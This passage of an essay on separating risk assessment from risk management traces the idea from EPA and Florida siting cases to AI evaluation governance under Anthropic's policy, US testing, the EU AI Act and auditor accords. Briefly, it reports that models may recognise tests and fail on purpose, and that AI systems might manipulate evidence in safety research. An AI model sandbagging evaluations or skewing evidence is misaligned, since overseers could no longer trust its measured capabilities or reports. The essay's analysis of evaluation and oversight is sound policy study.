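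The dispute over a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, followed this pattern. Draft results put the cancer risk to a nearby resident below 1 in a million, but many opponents did not change their minds. Some believed that incinerators encourage industry to produce more hazardous waste. Others objected that the definitive assessment had to wait for test burns, by which time the owners had spent so much on construction that the government could hardly refuse permission. Neighbours were already breathing pollution from other factories and wanted assessors to consider that too.

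More analysis would not have satisfied everyone there, because some of the people asking for it opposed incineration on principle. They presented their objection as a request for further study because a risk assessment of one incinerator could not address objections to incineration itself. The committee's approach would at least have revealed that disagreement at the start.

The committee redefined risk characterization as a summary that meets the needs of decision-makers and the people affected, and proposed an "analytic-deliberative process" for producing it. Analysis means answering factual questions with systematic methods, and deliberation means discussing an issue, reflecting on it together and trying to persuade one another. Officials, specialists and affected people would use both at every stage, as they formulated the problem, chose the options and outcomes to examine, gathered information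 and combined the results. They could return to an earlier stage because of what they learned in a later one.

Before gathering data, the organisers would ask what decision needs to be made, which outcomes people care about and who should take part. The committee thought standard procedures were often enough for routine decisions, such as permits, and that only occasional cases justified an extensive and expensive process.

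### How a Florida company chose a site

An appendix to the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* describes how the Florida Power Corporation looked for a site for a large coal-fired power station in the late 1980s. The company wanted to avoid choosing a site in private and then having to defend it. It set up one group of its own managers and staff, and another of eight prominent outsiders, including officials, academics, an environmental lawyer and representatives of environmental and business groups. Consultants helped each group list the qualities of a good site and give each quality a weight. They could then score every site on each quality, multiply the scores by the weights and add up the results.

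The search had five phases and took more than 18 months. The outsiders joined in the second phase, when 172 areas were still under consideration. The company's group set its weights first. The outsiders then revised the list of criteria, chose their own weights and explained their reasons, after which the company's group reconsidered. Each column of weights adds up to roughly 100:

| Criterion | Company, first weights | Outside advisers | Company, revised weights |
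|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of wetlands | 54 | 15 | 14 |
| Surface water quality | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| Nearness to strictly protected air quality areas | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Nearness to sensitive natural communities on land | 6 | 15 | 11 |
| Nearness to sensitive land uses | 6 | 15 | 11 |
| Nearness to urban areas | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Existing sources of air pollution | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on the county's tax base | 3 | 10 | 11 |
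| Nearness to already disturbed land | not used | 19 | 11 |

A site that did badly on wetlands lost more than half its possible score under the company's first weights, but only about a seventh under the revised ones. The outsiders also added the criterion about disturbed land because they feared that a power station in a remote, unspoiled place would attract urban sprawl.

The consultants then ranked the 172 areas twice. They selected 59 using the outsiders' weights and 57 using the company's revised weights, with 55 areas on both lists. All 61 areas on either list went forward, and more detailed data reduced them to 21. In the fourth phase the outsiders added two further criteria, which favoured sites where the power station could serve some broader purpose, such as reusing damaged land or cooling the plant with sewage, and places with enough people within 9 to 25 miles to provide roads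 and services. Six sites remained, and in the last phase the groups agreed on a preferred site and two alternatives.

The outsiders at first suspected that the company would ignore them, but changed their minds when they saw it redraw the map. Licensing then went fairly smoothly, and two members who might have been expected to oppose the company publicly supported the process. The case has clear limits, though. The company picked the eight outsiders, and because time was short, its staff and the consultants drafted the initial criteria. The groups discussed where to build a coal-fired power station after the company had decided that it wanted one. The committee criticised the planners of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste store in Nevada for a similar omission, because they had not made a convincing case that the country needed a permanent store yet.

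Most of what the Florida groups debated was also risk management in the Red Book's sense. How much a wetland matters compared with a county's tax revenue is a value judgment, and the consultants kept it separate from the measurements of each site. The case supports letting affected people choose what assessors measure, but it is not evidence against the conceptual distinction between assessment and management. It is also not strong evidence that the process works in general. The National Academies committee acknowledged that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples and that success had no clear definition. In another of its examples, a negotiation over chlorine by-products in drinking water, the representative of small water suppliers walked out and lobbied Congress instead, apparently with some success.

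### Starting from the options

EPA later asked the National Research Council for practical ways to improve its assessments over the next 20 years. The resulting report, *Science and Decisions* (2009), proposed a three-phase framework. *A Framework for the Next Generation of Risk Science* summarises the phases as formulating the problem and setting the scope, planning and conducting the assessment, and managing the risk. The new element was that managers and assessors would identify possible courses of action at the beginning, and the assessors would then concentrate on the facts that distinguish those options. Levy (2009), in *An Overview of "Science and Decisions"*, described assessment as a way of comparing options, "not as an end in itself".

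This can save a lot of work. If a cheap filter would remove nearly all of the invented substance from the air, an agency may decide to require it without settling whether the substance has a threshold. If the only option is to close a factory, that question matters much more and may justify years of research. Sexton and Linder (2010), in *The Role of Cumulative Risk Assessment in Decisions about Environmental Justice*, explain how the 2009 committee applied the idea to neighbourhoods with many hazards at once. Assessors would consider only the hazards that a practical measure could change and those that alter the effects of such hazards. Otherwise they could keep adding hazards indefinitely.

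The drawback is that whoever lists the options gains influence over the science. An assessment that compares three filters will not show that the factory could have used a safer chemical. *Toward Improved Risk-Based Decision-Making*, the ninth chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, describes a framework meant to prevent this by having EPA consider a wider range of options and involve more outsiders. The 2009 committee kept the conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management, and insisted that managers not bend the estimates towards the option they prefer. It advised EPA to replace a default only when an alternative was clearly more plausible, which favours stability over either side's 1994 principle.

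The advice on planning is now standard in written guidance. *Review of human health exposure assessment frameworks in the United States* (2026) describes modern guidance as starting with planning and problem formulation, before any quantitative work. Practice may lag behind the guidance. In *Practical Opportunities to Improve the Impact of Health Risk Assessment*, Bizjak, Kontić and Kontić (2022) surveyed people involved in assessments or decisions and found that they still had different ideas about what an assessment is for.

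### The case for strict separation

Not everyone welcomed the move towards more interaction. Menning and colleagues cite a 2020 article in *Risk Analysis* in which Anderson, Omenn and Turnham urge regulators to keep science strictly apart from judgment, "as originally called for in the Red Book". Elizabeth Anderson helped to run EPA's Carcinogen Assessment Group in its early years, and Gilbert Omenn chaired a presidential and congressional commission on risk in the 1990s.

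There are good reasons for such a separation. Scientists have no special authority to decide how cautious a country should be, and the public can't remove them if it dislikes their choice. As Jeffrey's argument implies, an estimate that contains one agency's values is less useful to another agency that applies a different law. Frequent meetings between managers and assessors also give managers more chances to say which answer they would like. Even the National Academies committee of 1996, which largely avoided the terms "risk assessment" and "risk management", conceded that the distinction helps insulate science from political pressure and separate the size of a risk from the cost of reducing it.

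However, the phrase is only partly right as a reading of the Red Book. The 1983 committee thought nobody could remove policy from an assessment, and it asked agencies to label that policy. It also wanted assessors and managers to keep talking, and too little contact causes problems as well. Menning and colleagues report a 2018 study of food safety in China, where the law separates assessors from managers. The study found severe delays in decisions when the two groups lacked formal ways to work together on framing a problem and evaluating the results.

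## AI evaluators and the people who decide on release

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) applies the Red Book directly to AI in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The paper proposes safety measures for a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Red Book stopped short of fully separating the staff who assess risks from those who manage them, but recommends separate staff anyway.

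### A risk monitoring team for a government project

Under this proposal, a risk monitoring team would only estimate risk. At each checkpoint, such as the start of training or the first use of a finished model inside the project, the team would report how likely each bad outcome was if the project went ahead. It would also estimate the total risk of catastrophe and forecast the risk several steps in advance. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would decide whether to train or deploy a model. The technical teams would have to convince the board that the next step was safe, and the board would get its risk estimates from the separate monitoring team.

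Hastings-Woodhouse argues for the separate team because the stakes are enormous and because geopolitical competition could distort people's incentives and their perception of the risk. A project leader who thinks a rival country is a few months behind has a motive to believe the next model is safe.

The 1983 committee feared that separate assessors would lose touch with the decision, report too late and make policy choices that nobody was accountable for. The proposal deals fairly well with the first two problems. The team reports at fixed checkpoints, technical staff must tell it about dangerous capabilities, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests weekly meetings with the safety and compliance teams. The team would also belong to the project, which makes this a separation within an agency. The committee had left that option open, so the proposal departs from the Red Book less than it appears to.

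But weekly meetings may not be enough. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail, but they were scattered across many teams and the organisation never put their knowledge together. Kroll and colleagues also warn that people can come to perform risk management as an end in itself, which could easily happen with weekly meetings.

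Accountability is a harder problem. Hastings-Woodhouse treats assessment as just describing the risk as accurately as possible, which leaves out risk assessment policy. But Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that there are no well-established methods for forecasting an AI catastrophe and that experts disagree widely. The team's figures would therefore depend heavily on its assumptions, much as cancer estimates depended on the choice of low-dose model. The proposal doesn't specify who would choose those assumptions. The board could choose them in advance, through something like inference guidelines, since Hastings-Woodhouse already wants it to set the acceptable level of risk.

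Hastings-Woodhouse admits that one of the proposal's boundaries is not a "bright line". The board is meant to judge whether a model is technically safe and leave its strategic use to others, but fear of falling behind an adversary could affect how much risk the members tolerate, even if they don't intend it. This boundary differs from the Red Book's, because deciding that a model is safe enough already involves judging how much risk is acceptable. The fear could also affect the risk monitoring team, whose members would work for the same project.

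### One hundred failed attempts

Most evaluators today measure something narrower than the probability of catastrophe, such as whether a model can do a particular dangerous task. Even this involves policy choices. Suppose, for example, that testers ask a model 100 times to break into a simulated company network, and it fails every time. If the trials are independent and the model's true success rate is *p*, the probability of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03. The testers can report, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is no higher than about 3%.

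The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The 3% figure also depends on the confidence level the testers chose. The same 100 failures give an upper bound of 2.3% at 90% confidence and 4.5% at 99%. To lower the bound to 1% at 95% confidence, they would need 299 failures in a row.

How hard the testers tried can matter much more. The bound applies only to the model as they tested it, with their instructions, tools and time limit. If a second team gives the same model better tools and it succeeds in 5 of 100 trials, the upper bound becomes about 10%, though neither team miscalculated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, records in the history of its safety policy that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step (Anthropic 2026). The company disclosed this in October 2024 and thought it unlikely that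 the tests had substantially underestimated its models.

More trials would not help if the model recognised the test and failed on purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, models are increasingly likely to identify some tasks as tests and behave differently in them. The report also cautions that finding no danger doesn't show that the danger is low, particularly when testers have limited access or resources.

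The choice of tools, effort and confidence level is risk assessment policy. Officials could settle much of it beforehand in an inference guideline, which might require testers to use any tool a criminal group could buy and to report a 95% bound. A developer that chose these things after seeing the results could pick whichever combination made its model look safest.

Whether 3% is acceptable is a matter of risk management. That depends on how much damage a successful attack would do, what other safeguards exist and how useful the model is. Assessors can supply some of the facts. For example, if the success rate really is 3%, a user who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. But assessors can't determine from such facts whether the benefits of release justify the risk.

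### Where AI frameworks draw the line

Writers on AI risk disagree about where to place the judgment of whether a risk is acceptable. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divided risk management into five stages and defined risk assessment as understanding a risk and determining its level, which is close to the Red Book's definition. The 2026 edition divides risk management into four components, one of which combines determining the level of risk with comparing it "against established criteria to assess acceptability or the need for mitigation".

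*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) has developers begin by deciding how much risk to tolerate, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developers then use risk modelling to translate this tolerance into pairs of thresholds. One threshold in each pair applies to a sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and the other to the strength of the safeguards. A model that reaches the first threshold must have safeguards that meet the second. For a given tolerance, a higher danger threshold requires better safeguards.

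In the Red Book's terms, setting a tolerance is risk management, but it can still come first. People who commit to a limit in advance can't quietly move it when they see the results, and testers can use the limit to work out how precise they need to be. In the invented example, testers given a tolerance of 1% would know that 100 trials were too few. But testers who know the limit may choose methods that produce a result just below it, so somebody needs to fix the methods in advance too.

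Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. They give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers usually set their tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders can't easily work out what it is.

Other frameworks separate risk assessment from decision-making at a different point. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) includes "What is unacceptable?" among the questions for risk assessment and places the choice to deploy or block a model in a later stage, governance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework makes executives responsible for decisions about risk. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025),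 which adapts that framework to general-purpose AI, covers thresholds for unacceptable risk under the "Map" function and executives' responsibility under a separate function, "Govern".

These differences in vocabulary would do little harm if every document named the person who chose the limit. When a document doesn't, a reader who learns that a model was judged acceptable in a "risk assessment" may mistake someone's decision about risks and benefits for a scientific result.

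### Who measures and who decides now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, doesn't cite the Red Book but resembles it in several ways. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic publishes the final version with some redactions. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. This keeps an argument for release out of the risk estimate, as the 1983 committee wanted.

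The policy is less like the Red Book in how it handles the decision. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer determine whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, and the report itself must explain why the benefits justify the risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 companies, had found it unclear whether Anthropic's officer made decisions or only advised on and challenged them. Version 3.4 clearly makes the officer a decision-maker. The review gave eight of the companies zero for executive risk officers, so most had no comparable post.

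Anthropic's test results now have fewer automatic consequences than they once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy, from 2023, specified the safeguards each capability level required and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and no longer commits the company to follow those recommendations unilaterally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because its models add little to the risk that other developers create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and at the end of November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing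 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

The US government also tests models. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. A voluntary framework followed in August. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a testing window of up to 30 days before release and a classified threshold. The government didn't publish the framework, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026).

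Outsiders cannot check whether the government applies a secret rule consistently, as they could with the Red Book's published guidelines, though there may be good security reasons for hiding some details of a test for dangerous capabilities. It is also unclear how voluntary the testing feels to a company. Fortune reports that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before they became available again. After that, a developer may treat an official tester's advice as an order.

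The European Union has given scientists and officials different roles. Under its AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to a general-purpose model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The AI Office can then evaluate the model, and the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, with fines for refusal. Because the panel only advises, it resembles the review panels the Red Book favoured. The separation is weaker than in EU food safety, because the Commission, through the AI Office, can both investigate a model and decide what to do about it. Developers still do much of the testing and don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

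Outside audits are about to become more common in the United States. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, but there is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

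Much will depend on what the companies ask their auditors to examine. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without judging how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review of this limited kind about once a year, separate from the outside review of its Risk Reports.

| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold | Who measures | Who decides | Does a finding bind anyone? |
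|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Its own experts, with outside reviewers in some cases | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | No outside finding does |
| US government testing | The government, in a classified document | Government evaluators | The developer, unless the government uses other powers | No, but export controls do |
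| EU AI Act | The law defines which models face extra duties; developers set their own limits for acceptable risk | Developers, and the AI Office if it investigates | The developer at release; the Commission can intervene | The panel's alert doesn't; the Commission's demands do |
| White House Accord | Control standards are due in January 2027 | An internal team and an auditor, both chosen by the company | The company | No |

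In all four arrangements, the developer normally decides whether to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable. The Red Book could assume that the risk manager was a public agency, answerable to Congress and the courts. When the manager is a company, separating assessment from management can protect the risk estimate, but it doesn't make the decision accountable to the public.

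### Independence from the developer

Evaluator independence, meaning freedom from the developer's control, is different from separating assessment and decision. A company's testers may report their measurements and take no part in the release decision, yet still depend on the company for their salaries. A regulator that both tested and licensed models would be independent of the developers but would combine assessment with management, as OSHA's standards directorate did. Hastings-Woodhouse's risk monitoring team would be separate from the decision-makers but not independent of the project.

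Companies don't always use "independent" in this sense. Under Nvidia's framework, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, an independent committee, such as Nvidia's own AI ethics committee, should approve the risk assessment for models in the highest risk category. The ethics committee's members may well be independent of the team that built the model, but not of Nvidia.

The auditors under the White House Accord will come from outside the companies, but the companies will hire them, so an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports address this more directly. Reviewing organisations may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Anthropic also excludes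 teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies. That wording seems to permit a firm that earns most of its income from AI developers.

Evaluators also need access, which can be hard to combine with independence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and proposes making such evaluators part of US law. Embedded evaluators should be able to find problems that a brief outside test would miss, but they will also spend their days among the people whose work they judge. This is why Campos and colleagues want a company's audit function to be isolated from peer pressure, and embedding makes that harder.

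For Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Claude reviewed the company's assessment of the danger that its models might act against the company's intentions. The review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it cannot count as independent because the assessment is about Claude models. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems might manipulate the evidence as they do more of the research behind risk assessments.

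Even a fully independent review can come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that the company judges "highly capable" and the published version omits information important to judging the risk, although the trust can request a review at other times. Ordinarily, the two executives approve the report and then send it to the board and trust. The outside reviewers receive it within another week and have 30 days to comment. They can criticise the company in public, but the executives may already have made their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete these reviews before the board and trust consider the report. The 1983 committee wanted independent review to come earlier still, before an agency announced its intentions.
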